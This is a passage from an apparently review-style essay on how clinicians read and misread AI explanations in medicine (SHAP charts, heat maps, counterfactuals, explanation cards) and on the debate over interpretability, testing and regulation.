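Another participant, a psychologist, wanted to know why certain background details counted. In one example, not knowing which treatment to apply for was among the three strongest features in favour of depression. The psychologist complained that the explanation "doesn't tell the story why the item is important", and said that even a guess at the reason would increase their confidence. A language model could supply a convincing guess for almost any feature, whether or not the guess was true, and the psychologist would apparently have trusted the system more.

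Most of the heart specialists and other cardiovascular staff interviewed for *Prescribing a dose of transparency* liked the SHAP charts. One approved because the chart ranked NT-proBNP, a blood marker of strain on the heart, highest, as they would have guessed. Another said, "I don't know what a SHAP value is". After a brief explanation, most found the charts intuitive.

One participant suggested adding normal ranges. These would help clinicians read the patient's test results but could lead them to misread the SHAP values, because SHAP compares the patient's prediction with the average prediction over the background data, not with a healthy person's. If most people in that data have heart failure, a normal blood test can receive a large negative SHAP value.

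*Ethical and Explainable AI in Reusable MLOps Pipelines* (Hossain, Khan and colleagues, 2026) gives the clearest example of a causal reading. In its small pilot, ten cardiologists and internists looked at explanations of heart disease predictions, including counterfactuals such as a statement that reducing cholesterol by 40 mg/dL would lower the risk by 15%. The clinicians welcomed these for counselling patients, and one said, "I can tell the patient what to change".

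But the 15% describes only the model's output, and treating the patient's cholesterol could have a larger or smaller effect. The clinician's mistake is understandable because the statement reads like a claim about treatment. A paper's title can lead readers to the same mistake. *Clinical and Behavioral Determinants of Type 2 Diabetes Remission After Bariatric Surgery* uses SHAP to rank its "determinants", and only the text explains that the rankings are specific to the model and suitable for generating hypotheses.

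### Seven radiologists and five heat maps

Clinicians can also reject a model because of its explanations. *Multimodal Attention-Aware Fusion for Diagnosing Distal Myopathy* (Abbaspour Onari, Magister and colleagues, 2025) presents a network that detects a group of inherited muscle diseases on MRI scans with 94.8% accuracy. Seven radiologists, mostly residents and clinical researchers with one to nine years of experience, marked the relevant areas on five scans and reviewed the network's heat maps for them.

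The researchers measured what share of each map's heat fell inside each radiologist's outline. They report averages from 0.05 to 0.41 for the seven radiologists, although the lowest figure in their table is 0.03. For every radiologist, then, most of the heat fell, on average, outside the area they had marked.

These scores depend heavily on who drew the outline. For the fifth scan, one radiologist's outline contained 84% of the heat and another's contained none. The radiologists' outlines also differed from the reference outlines drawn by a senior colleague, which contained between 47% and 97% of the area the radiologists marked.

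In their comments, the radiologists called the maps "very broad and generic" and objected to colour outside the muscles. Some had expected the red areas to be more symmetrical. None of the seven agreed that the maps avoided irrelevant or misleading areas.

A few comments suggest that the radiologists did not all take red to mean the same thing. One praised a map for helping to "identify the healthier part of the muscle", and another complained that a map covered only some of the healthy tissue. The overlap scores, however, rest on the assumption that the heat should fall on diseased muscle. If the meaning of the colours isn't stated, one radiologist can approve of a map for highlighting healthy tissue while another faults it for the same thing.

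Five of the seven radiologists said they distrusted the model, and the other two leaned towards distrust. It is unclear whether their distrust was justified. The researchers blurred each scan bit by bit, starting with either the most or the least highlighted areas, and the order made almost no difference to the model's output (0.002 on average, on a scale from −1 to 1). Blurring may have been too weak a test, but the result gives little reason to think the maps showed what the model relied on.

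The radiologists may therefore have rejected an accurate model because of unfaithful maps, which Saporta and colleagues called the nightmare scenario. Or the model may have been using something spread across the whole image, such as a difference between scanners, and the radiologists were right to distrust it. The accuracy figure can't show which is true because the model was tested on scans from the same collection it learned from, even though no patient had images in both the training and test sets.

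### A survey of 33 physicians

Wagner and Schlippe (2026), in *A User-Centric Analysis of Explainability in AI-Based Medical Image Diagnosis*, found that 88% of their 33 participants considered it important for an AI to explain its diagnosis, and 64% strongly agreed. Wagner and Schlippe call them all physicians, but 15% were medical students. Most participants had little or no experience with AI diagnosis, so they were largely stating what they expected to need.

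The participants compared eight kinds of explanation for chest X-rays with a bare diagnosis. They preferred a box drawn around the abnormality together with a written report, which scored 4.18 out of 5 for understandability, compared with 3.24 for the bare diagnosis and 2.73 for the heat map. They also rated the heat map worse than the bare diagnosis for speed. Kayser and colleagues' participants also preferred text to heat maps, even though text alone made them less accurate when the AI's advice was wrong.

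The paper reports that 50% of participants trusted false AI diagnoses. Each participant saw one correct and one false diagnosis with each format, and the 50% combines the results for the false ones across all formats. It is therefore a share of responses rather than of participants, and every participant might have accepted about half of the false diagnoses.

The figure is hard to interpret for other reasons. Wagner and Schlippe do not say what counted as trusting a diagnosis. Their survey had no stage without AI, so we can't tell whether some participants would have made the same mistakes alone. Each format had only one false diagnosis, so a format may have done badly because its X-ray was harder.

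The survey also does not show how people respond to a real model's explanations, because the researchers assembled at least some of the examples from public images and reports. In one published example, the AI's diagnosis is atelectasis, but the report offered as its explanation describes a small pneumothorax and otherwise clear lungs. A careful reader of the report could have noticed the contradiction without looking at the X-ray. Even with the favourite format, 32% of participants' diagnoses were wrong and another 20% were partly wrong.

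### Ratings of words, symptoms and stories

Fong, Wang and colleagues (2026) made a more specific comparison in *CHiRPE*, using new ways of presenting SHAP values that they developed with clinicians. Their system uses an interview transcript to estimate whether a young person is at high risk of psychosis. Twenty-eight clinical experts, including psychiatrists, psychologists and trained research assistants, rated how interpretable each format was, whereas the ten clinicians in the heart disease pilot rated usefulness.

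| Study | Format | Average rating out of 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Fong and colleagues | SHAP bars for single words | 2.18 |
| | Words coloured by SHAP value | 2.50 |
| | SHAP bars for whole symptoms | 3.71 |
| | Symptom bars with a written narrative | 4.32 |
| Hossain and colleagues | SHAP overview of the whole model | 4.5 |
| | Counterfactuals | 4.2 |
| | LIME | 3.1 |

Psychiatrists presumably prefer symptoms to single words because they diagnose by symptoms. But the narrative is connected to the classifier only indirectly. One language model summarises each part of the interview, and the classifier reads the summaries. SHAP then identifies the sentence that pushed the prediction most towards high risk, and a second language model writes a narrative from that sentence, its neighbours and a quotation from the interview.

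In the paper's example, the sentence SHAP selected says the person constantly dwells on past problems. The narrative also mentions weekly episodes of intense, unexplained guilt. A psychiatrist would probably find the guilt more striking, and would have no way of knowing that it was missing from that sentence. The experts rated the symptom bars with a narrative highest, but a rating can't show whether the extra material mattered to the classifier.

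Clinicians in the heart disease pilot liked one chart best, a ranking of the features that matter most across all patients. They liked seeing immediately which features were important. Like any global explanation, the chart does not explain the prediction for an individual patient.

Five clinicians rated the SHAP explanations in the diabetes study, and their average scores ranged from 3.60 to 4.60. The highest score was for how well the rankings fitted clinical experience. *Clinical and Behavioral Determinants of Type 2 Diabetes Remission After Bariatric Surgery* warns against treating these scores as evidence of clinical benefit, and the warning applies to the other ratings too. In Nagendran and colleagues' prescribing experiment, doctors' ratings of explanations did not correlate with how closely they followed the advice.

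### How seldom researchers test understanding

Many studies rely on ratings of this kind. *A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare* (Donoso-Guzmán, Sirka Kacafírková and colleagues, 2025) examined 82 studies in which people used explanations from a working AI model. Of these, 33 assessed understanding, and 17 of those did so only by asking participants how well they understood. Only two used questionnaires to test participants' beliefs about how the system worked, and one more explored those beliefs with open questions.

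The review distinguishes understanding an explanation from understanding the model. In one of its studies, most experts found the charts easy to interpret and could name the features with the most and least influence, yet the explanations did not make the model clear to them. Asking "Was the explanation easy to understand?" would not reveal this problem. It also would not reveal that a clinician had mistaken a SHAP value for the effect of a treatment, because that clinician would sincerely answer yes.

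A better test would show clinicians a SHAP chart and ask them to predict the model's output for a slightly different patient. The answer choices would include "cannot tell from this chart", which would be correct for many models.

Faithfulness gets even less attention. Only one of the 82 studies assessed whether the reasons in the explanation matched those the model had used, and it used a formula rather than asking users. By contrast, 25 studies looked at whether explanations contained what users expected to see, which the review found was linked to users' trust, confidence and opinion of the model's competence. An explanation method that always gave the textbook reasons would do well on such measures, even if the model had not used those reasons.

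Many of the studies were also small. Of the 41 that used only quantitative methods, 21 had 16 participants or fewer. Trust research similarly relies on self-report. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* counts 57 studies that measured trust, 41 of them mainly by asking people about it. Of the 53 studies in the review that dealt with explanations or uncertainty, 38 reported benefits, and 22 found that some formats increased mental effort or over-reliance.

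### Explanations in daily use

Most of this evidence comes from prototypes and invented or selected cases. Clinicians in these studies look at an explanation because a researcher has asked for their opinion of it, but on a busy ward they may never open it.

*Stakeholder perspectives towards diagnostic artificial intelligence* (Kuo, Freethy and colleagues, 2024) reviews 44 qualitative studies. Many were about hypothetical AI, but several were about tools in routine use. In one, 14 radiologists at a German hospital used a tool for diagnosing stroke. Some evaluated its results whether or not they matched their own view, some valued it mainly when it confirmed their findings, and some found no benefit in it. In another, 20 doctors and nurses at a US hospital were generally willing to trust a sepsis system without fully understanding it. In a third, researchers spent three years observing a Dutch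 hospital that used 15 AI tools.

These studies describe how clinicians respond to an AI's results. Kuo and colleagues' summaries of them do not report how often anyone opened an explanation or what they did next. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* mentions a deployed sepsis alert whose evaluators tracked how often it led to action, but this doesn't show whether staff had looked at the reasons for the alert. Hospital software could fairly easily record when staff open an explanation.

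Prototype studies hint at what clinicians would do. Donoso-Guzmán and colleagues cite a study of sleep recordings in which participants moved on with confidence when the system had highlighted the parts they considered important. One user went back to the recording to check her own reasoning when the system's prediction differed from hers.

One of the Danish psychologists expected to look only at the chart of probabilities and to click further if the case was not clear-cut. This is a sensible way for a screener with many applications to save time, but it would leave the explanation unopened whenever the model was confident, even if its prediction was wrong.

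## Proposed remedies and how well they have been tested

Some critics think medicine would lose little if clinicians stopped using AI explanations, which can mislead them. These critics would rather test the models more thoroughly. Others want models that people can interpret directly, explanations that come with instructions, or better training for clinicians.

### Testing instead of explaining

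When Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam described the interpretability gap, they preferred testing to explanations. Babic, Gerke and colleagues made a similar case to regulators in *Beware explanations from AI in health care* (2021). They argue that a typical explanation comes from a second, simpler algorithm fitted to the outputs of the black box. It need not give the actual reasons for a prediction, and it can leave doctors with a false impression that they understand the model, which they call "ersatz understanding". Doctors may then become overconfident, because people easily turn a simple explanation into a story that suits what they already believe.

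Babic and colleagues argue that regulators should assess how a device performs when its intended users operate it, and should give more weight to clinical trials, at least for some higher-risk devices. Most of the AI devices that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had cleared by 2021 only had to be substantially equivalent to a device already on the market, which usually did not require a trial.

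The argument relies on a comparison with drugs. Doctors prescribed aspirin for nearly a century without knowing how it worked, an example that *The Virtues of Interpretable Medical AI* (Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard, 2023) takes from the philosopher Alex John London. Many doctors also know little about the trials behind the drugs they prescribe but trust the people who checked them. London calls a blanket preference for simpler models a "lethal prejudice" unless there is some assurance that other benefits to patients make up for the lost accuracy.

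Babic and colleagues' description of explanation methods is too narrow. It fits LIME, which builds a small linear model around one case. But a counterfactual, or a rerun with part of the image covered, comes from the black-box model itself and can be exactly true of it. They even suggest that users should be able to request outputs for changed inputs, which is close to a rerun.

The main objection to relying on tests, which Grote (2023) raises in *The Allure of Simplicity*, is that a doctor can't tell from an average when to doubt a particular prediction. Suppose a model in a trial is right for 760 of the 800 patients X-rayed on a fixed machine (95%), but for only 140 of the 200 X-rayed in bed on a portable one (70%). A doctor who knows only the overall average of 90% (900 of 1,000) will trust the model too much for a patient X-rayed in bed.

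Grote adds that people often think a drug's measured effect will carry over to other hospitals, while a model's accuracy may not hold even at another hospital in the same city. One model for diabetic eye disease outperformed specialists during development, but at a hospital in Thailand it could not grade many images because of poor lighting.

Supporters of testing can argue that finer tests would solve much of this. Developers could report accuracy separately for each scanner, ward and patient group, and the model could include an uncertainty estimate with each prediction. Neither requires explaining the prediction. Finer tests can't protect a group that nobody thought to examine, but post-hoc explanations have a similar weakness. In Adebayo and colleagues' experiments with planted shortcuts, no method reliably exposed a shortcut that the user didn't already suspect. Doctors need information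 about individual predictions, but it doesn't follow that heat maps or SHAP values provide it.

### The defence of interpretability

London argues that preferring interpretable models to more accurate ones is a lethal prejudice. Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard reply that preferring accurate black boxes may be one too, because a diagnostic model helps patients only through the clinicians who use it, and clinicians may ignore a model they can't understand.

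Suppose doctors working alone are right 80% of the time, a black box is right 92% of the time, and a more readable model is right 88% of the time. If doctors adopt the black box's answer in a random 40% of cases, they will be right 84.8% of the time. If they adopt the readable model's answer in a random 80% of cases, they will be right 86.4% of the time, so the less accurate model improves their accuracy more.

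The weak point is the assumption that clinicians will use interpretable systems more than opaque ones. Hatherley and colleagues cite research in which people more often rejected algorithms that seemed opaque. But in a study by Nicolson and colleagues, sonographers still relied too little on an accurate model after seeing its explanations.

The objection is also stronger against London's slogan than against the call for trials, because a trial with the intended users would record every time a doctor ignored the model. Both sides want evidence about patients' health, but in 2023 Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard found little, even for the most accurate systems. They did not think post-hoc explanations could settle the dispute, since these are approximate and incomplete, and can describe a judgment without showing that it is good.

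*In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI* (Hatherley, Aastrup Munch and Bjerring, 2025) argues that a post-hoc explanation can be useful without replicating the model's reasoning. Its best evidence is an experiment in which radiologists looking for lung lesions on chest X-rays were 4.7 percentage points more accurate with heat maps than with the AI's answer alone. Experts who saw explanations were also more likely to follow the AI when it was right and to overrule it when it was wrong. If the explanations had only made the AI more persuasive, experts would not have overruled its wrong answers more often.

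By contrast, Digital Health Insights (2026) reports on a *Nature Medicine* study in which primary care physicians and lay people judged images of skin lesions, and adding an explanation to the AI's prediction sometimes did more harm than good. Together with the earlier experiments, this result makes it hard to defend or reject post-hoc explanations as a class.

The 2025 paper also cites a study in which explanations helped people predict how a model's output would change when its inputs changed. That is the right thing to measure, but the result may not hold for every clinical model. For example, the two angina models in the section on SHAP values had identical explanations for one patient, even though they responded to age in opposite directions.

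Human experts often can't report how they reached a judgment either, and people rely on their explanations anyway. Hatherley, Aastrup Munch and Bjerring conclude from this that critics hold AI to an unfair standard. Babic, Cohen and Savulescu (2026), in *Justifiability and AI*, conclude instead that explanations are unnecessary. They note that an appeal judge reviews the reasons in a ruling without investigating what actually led the trial judge to the decision. In their view, people can trust a model if it is reliable and they can justify using it, even if nobody can explain it.

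This approach works better for a kidney transplant waiting list, one of the paper's examples, than for an X-ray. A hospital can justify the order of the list by patients' needs and chances of survival, and can check whether the results are fair. Those steps don't help a radiologist decide whether the model is wrong about a particular patient's pneumonia.

A good reason that isn't the real one also doesn't help predict future decisions, a practical problem that the 2025 paper acknowledges. Suppose a manager rejects an upgrade for lack of money but really fears losing influence. The budget may be a good reason, but finding the money won't change the manager's decision. Likewise, a doctor can't use a sound medical rationale to predict what a model will do with the next patient if that rationale played no part in the model's answer.

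### Models that people can read

Rudin proposes avoiding the problem by using inherently interpretable models instead. As Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard summarise the argument, simple models can often be as accurate as complex ones when the data consist of meaningful features, such as age and test results. Interpretability can also increase accuracy, because being able to read a model helps developers find faults in the data and build a better version. Rudin would allow black boxes in high-stakes decisions only if no interpretable model proves equally accurate.

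Caruana and colleagues' pneumonia model supports this, since its readable graphs exposed problems in the data at no apparent cost in accuracy.

Babic and colleagues, who criticize AI explanations, still favor interpretable models for some uses. They would use one to allocate scarce dialysis machines, even if it were somewhat less accurate, because patients are owed a clear procedure. For detecting abnormal heart rhythms on an electrocardiogram, they would use the more accurate black-box model.

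Simple models are harder to build for images, because a single pixel means nothing by itself and a short formula can't usefully combine millions of them. Babic and colleagues (2026) still favour simple models for critical decisions, but warn that for images or text there may be no simple model as accurate as a complex one. Grote therefore distinguishes a strong form of interpretability, such as a small decision tree, from a moderate form that combines a neural network with parts people can inspect.

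Grote's main example of the moderate form is a 2021 mammography model by Barnett, Rudin and colleagues. It compares the edge of a breast lesion with prototypes, which are typical edges learned from earlier images. Radiologists had marked the edges on some of the training images, and training penalised the network for using irrelevant areas. The model's AUC for recognising malignant lesions was about 0.84, compared with 0.91 for radiologists. Grote notes that it is unclear how well an unrestricted network would have done, or whether the prototypes reduce doctors' errors.

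Prototypes also bring back the question of what the model saw. The network compares images by their internal numbers, and two images can be close by that measure for a reason the reader would not guess. Suppose it describes each lesion by how spiky its edge is and how grainy the image is, but gives graininess ten times the weight:

| | Spikiness | Graininess | Distance from the new lesion |
|---|---|---|---|
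| New lesion | 2 | 9 | |
| Malignant prototype | 8 | 9 | 0.1 × 6 + 1 × 0 = 0.6 |
| Benign prototype | 2 | 3 | 0.1 × 0 + 1 × 6 = 6 |

A model might match a new lesion to a malignant prototype because both images are grainy, even though the lesion has the smooth edge of the benign prototype. Showing the malignant prototype would be a faithful explanation, since that comparison produced the answer. But a radiologist would still assume the model had matched the edges, and might look again at the smooth border until it seemed slightly spiky. Marking the edges during training limits which part of the image the network uses, but doesn't by itself determine which property it compares there.

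There is evidence for this risk. Grote notes that neural networks tend to rely on texture where people rely on shape. The sonographers who saw prototypes of fetal heads did not become significantly more accurate.

Grote cites experiments in which people had trouble spotting glitches even in quite simple models because they had too much information to take in.

A readable model gives people a chance to find its faults. Babic, Cohen and Savulescu imagine a transparent system for allocating organs that marks patients down for driving a red sports car. They use it to show that people can understand a system and still not trust it. The example is also a good argument for transparency, because people who can read the rule can remove it.

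### Instructions for reading an explanation

Günther and colleagues' explanation cards keep the black box and the SHAP values but add a statement of what the reader may conclude. This makes the provider, who has access to the model, responsible for checking the conclusions that a doctor is likely to draw. Their sample card is for a heart disease model and has four parts:

1. The result. The model gives the patient a score of 0.565 and classifies him as sick, as it does everyone with a positive score.
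2. The local region. The software finds the 50 most similar patients in the data and lists the range of values they cover. Here they are men aged 29 to 62, with a resting blood pressure of 112 to 160, cholesterol of 157 to 325 and similar limits on other features.
3. The plot. For each feature, such as age, a red dot shows this patient's SHAP value and blue dots show those of the similar patients. A blue line summarises how the SHAP values change with age.
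4. The envelope. The software takes each patient in the region, changes only the age and reruns the model. Two dotted lines mark the largest and smallest resulting changes in the prediction.

If the dotted lines stay close to the blue line, the plot is a fair guide to how the prediction changes with age. The card then says in plain language that the SHAP values "roughly reflect how age affects the prediction". If the lines are far apart, the card warns that the plot can't be read that way.

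The first angina model from the section on SHAP values shows why this helps. Its dependence plot rose with age for everyone. But changing a patient's age from young to old raises the predicted risk by 0.40 if the patient has no angina and lowers it by 0.20 if the patient has it. The dotted lines would therefore lie on either side of zero, and the doctor would see that age can raise or lower the prediction.

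The card also has limits. A region that runs from age 29 to 62 is wider than most doctors would expect from "similar patients". The envelope covers the patients the software tested, so another patient within the same ranges could fall outside it. A hurried reader could still mistake "how age affects the prediction" for a statement about heart disease.

Günther and colleagues also designed a card for counterfactuals, using a loan model. Its advice to an applicant is to save 100 German marks, with a note that this also holds for larger savings but not if the applicant opens a current account. A change in job or number of dependants might also alter the decision. The applicant in the earlier loan example would have learned from such a card whether saving more than the suggested amount was also enough.

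The strongest objection is that a clinician with little time may not read the cards. In interviews, clinicians favoured explanations they could take in at a glance, and Günther and colleagues concede that the SHAP card is fairly technical and hope for simpler ones. Providers could save time by generating the text from templates, but doctors would still need time to read it. The cards are also designed for tables of patient data, so they would not help with the heat map in the pneumonia example, although other researchers have proposed related cards for heat maps.

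Nobody has yet shown that the cards prevent misreadings, and Günther and colleagues leave user studies to future work. The closest evidence they cite is a 2024 study in which lay people found counterfactuals easier to understand when these gave a range of acceptable values. To test the cards directly, researchers could give doctors a SHAP plot with or without its card and ask how the prediction would change if the patient were ten years older.

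### Training clinicians and designing with them

Much of what a card says could also be taught to clinicians just once. *Causality in Explainable AI*, from CHAI, a British research hub on causality in healthcare, warns that clinicians may mistake the causes of a model's output for causes in the world. The paper expresses optimism that clinicians who know about this danger can judge for themselves how useful explanations are.

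*Explainable artificial intelligence in medical imaging* (2026), a teaching review for radiologists, gives more detailed advice. If one method highlights a lung mass and another the edge of the image, the review recommends that the radiologist consult the validation data, report the discrepancy to the vendor or the hospital's computing team, and make an independent judgment rather than simply choose the map that looks right.

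Training can correct a false belief about what a heat map means, but it can't teach a radiologist to recognise an unfaithful map by eye because, as the review itself says, a convincing but unfaithful map looks just like a faithful one. The review also advises radiologists to check whether the model attends to the correct region and to treat a wrong location as a warning sign. A wrong location is a reasonable cause to investigate, but Grad-CAM's brightest point often misses the finding even when the model is accurate, so a radiologist who follows this advice should expect many false alarms.

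Some earlier results suggest that general knowledge about AI is not enough. In Jacobs and colleagues' experiment, the clinicians most familiar with machine learning mostly ignored the recommendations, and a warning about shortcuts helped Adebayo and colleagues' participants little. Neither experiment tested a course on reading explanations. A useful trial of such a course would measure whether trained clinicians predict the model's behaviour better, since the course might only make them more suspicious.

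Explanations can also be used for teaching. Grote describes a study in which heat maps helped medical students notice signs they would otherwise have missed. The study did not settle whether this reduces diagnostic errors and, in any case, learning to read an image is different from learning to interpret the model.

Involving clinicians in design can reveal what they want to use an explanation for. *What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?* (2025) follows a team developing a model to predict cerebral palsy. The team first showed clinicians the predictions with no explanation, to find out what they would ask. The developers had expected questions about the model's inner workings, but the clinicians wanted to compare its predictions with their own judgment.

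In one case, a clinician saw signs of cerebral palsy and two colleagues did not. The model estimated the risk at 8%. The clinician went to the moment in the recording where the signs appeared, and the group compared what they saw with what the model had detected. An explanation that points to a moment in the recording suits this discussion well because everyone can check it.

Clinicians who compare the model with their own judgment are mainly testing the explanation's plausibility. The comparison will reassure them even if they and the model agree for different reasons. Designers who give clinicians what they ask for therefore still need to test faithfulness separately and ask clinicians what they think the explanation means.

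### What the law requires

Article 13 of the European Union's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be transparent enough for deployers, the professionals or organisations using them, to "interpret a system's output and use it appropriately". According to Günther and colleagues, the instructions for use must include, where applicable, the information deployers need to do so.

Under a 2026 amendment, these requirements apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone high-risk systems and from 2 August 2028 to systems built into products that other EU safety laws already cover. The original 2024 Act listed medical devices among those products, which would put most diagnostic software under the later date. European standards bodies are still writing the technical standards that providers will probably follow to show that they comply.

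The wording of Article 13 that Günther and colleagues quote does not require a heat map or a SHAP chart. They argue that explanation cards could help providers comply, which seems plausible because a card addresses interpretation directly. A heat map alone is harder to defend, because if radiologists regularly take it to show that the model found an opacity, it has not enabled them to interpret the output, even if it is faithful. But the quoted provisions don't say that a provider must test how users understand an explanation, so much may depend on the standards.

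Some proposed laws would require more than post-hoc methods can reliably deliver. A Canadian bill, which lapsed in 2025, would have required organisations to give people the "reasons or principal factors" behind an automated prediction about them. Babic and Cohen (2023) argue in *The Algorithmic Explainability "Bait and Switch"* that post-hoc explanations often can't identify the actual reasons, and that several explanations may fit the same prediction. A company could then nominally comply by providing a list of factors from which the person learns little about the decision. They would prefer lawmakers to choose openly between an interpretable model and a possibly more accurate black box.

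In the US, the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 exempts some decision-support software from regulation as a medical device. One condition is that health professionals can independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that they don't have to rely primarily on the software. The exemption doesn't cover software that analyses medical images, so the pneumonia model would count as a device whatever explanation came with it.

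For software that works from patient records, the FDA's 2022 guidance recommended a plain-language summary of the algorithm's logic, underlying data and validation results. A doctor could understand the summary and still not know why a particular patient received a high score. A doctor who misreads a SHAP chart, which appears to give that reason, has not reviewed the basis for the recommendation and may rely more heavily on the software as a result.

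A written rationale may serve the purpose of the US rule better, as long as the doctor has time to check its medical argument against the patient's records. The doctor could then make an independent judgment even if the model reached its answer in some other way.
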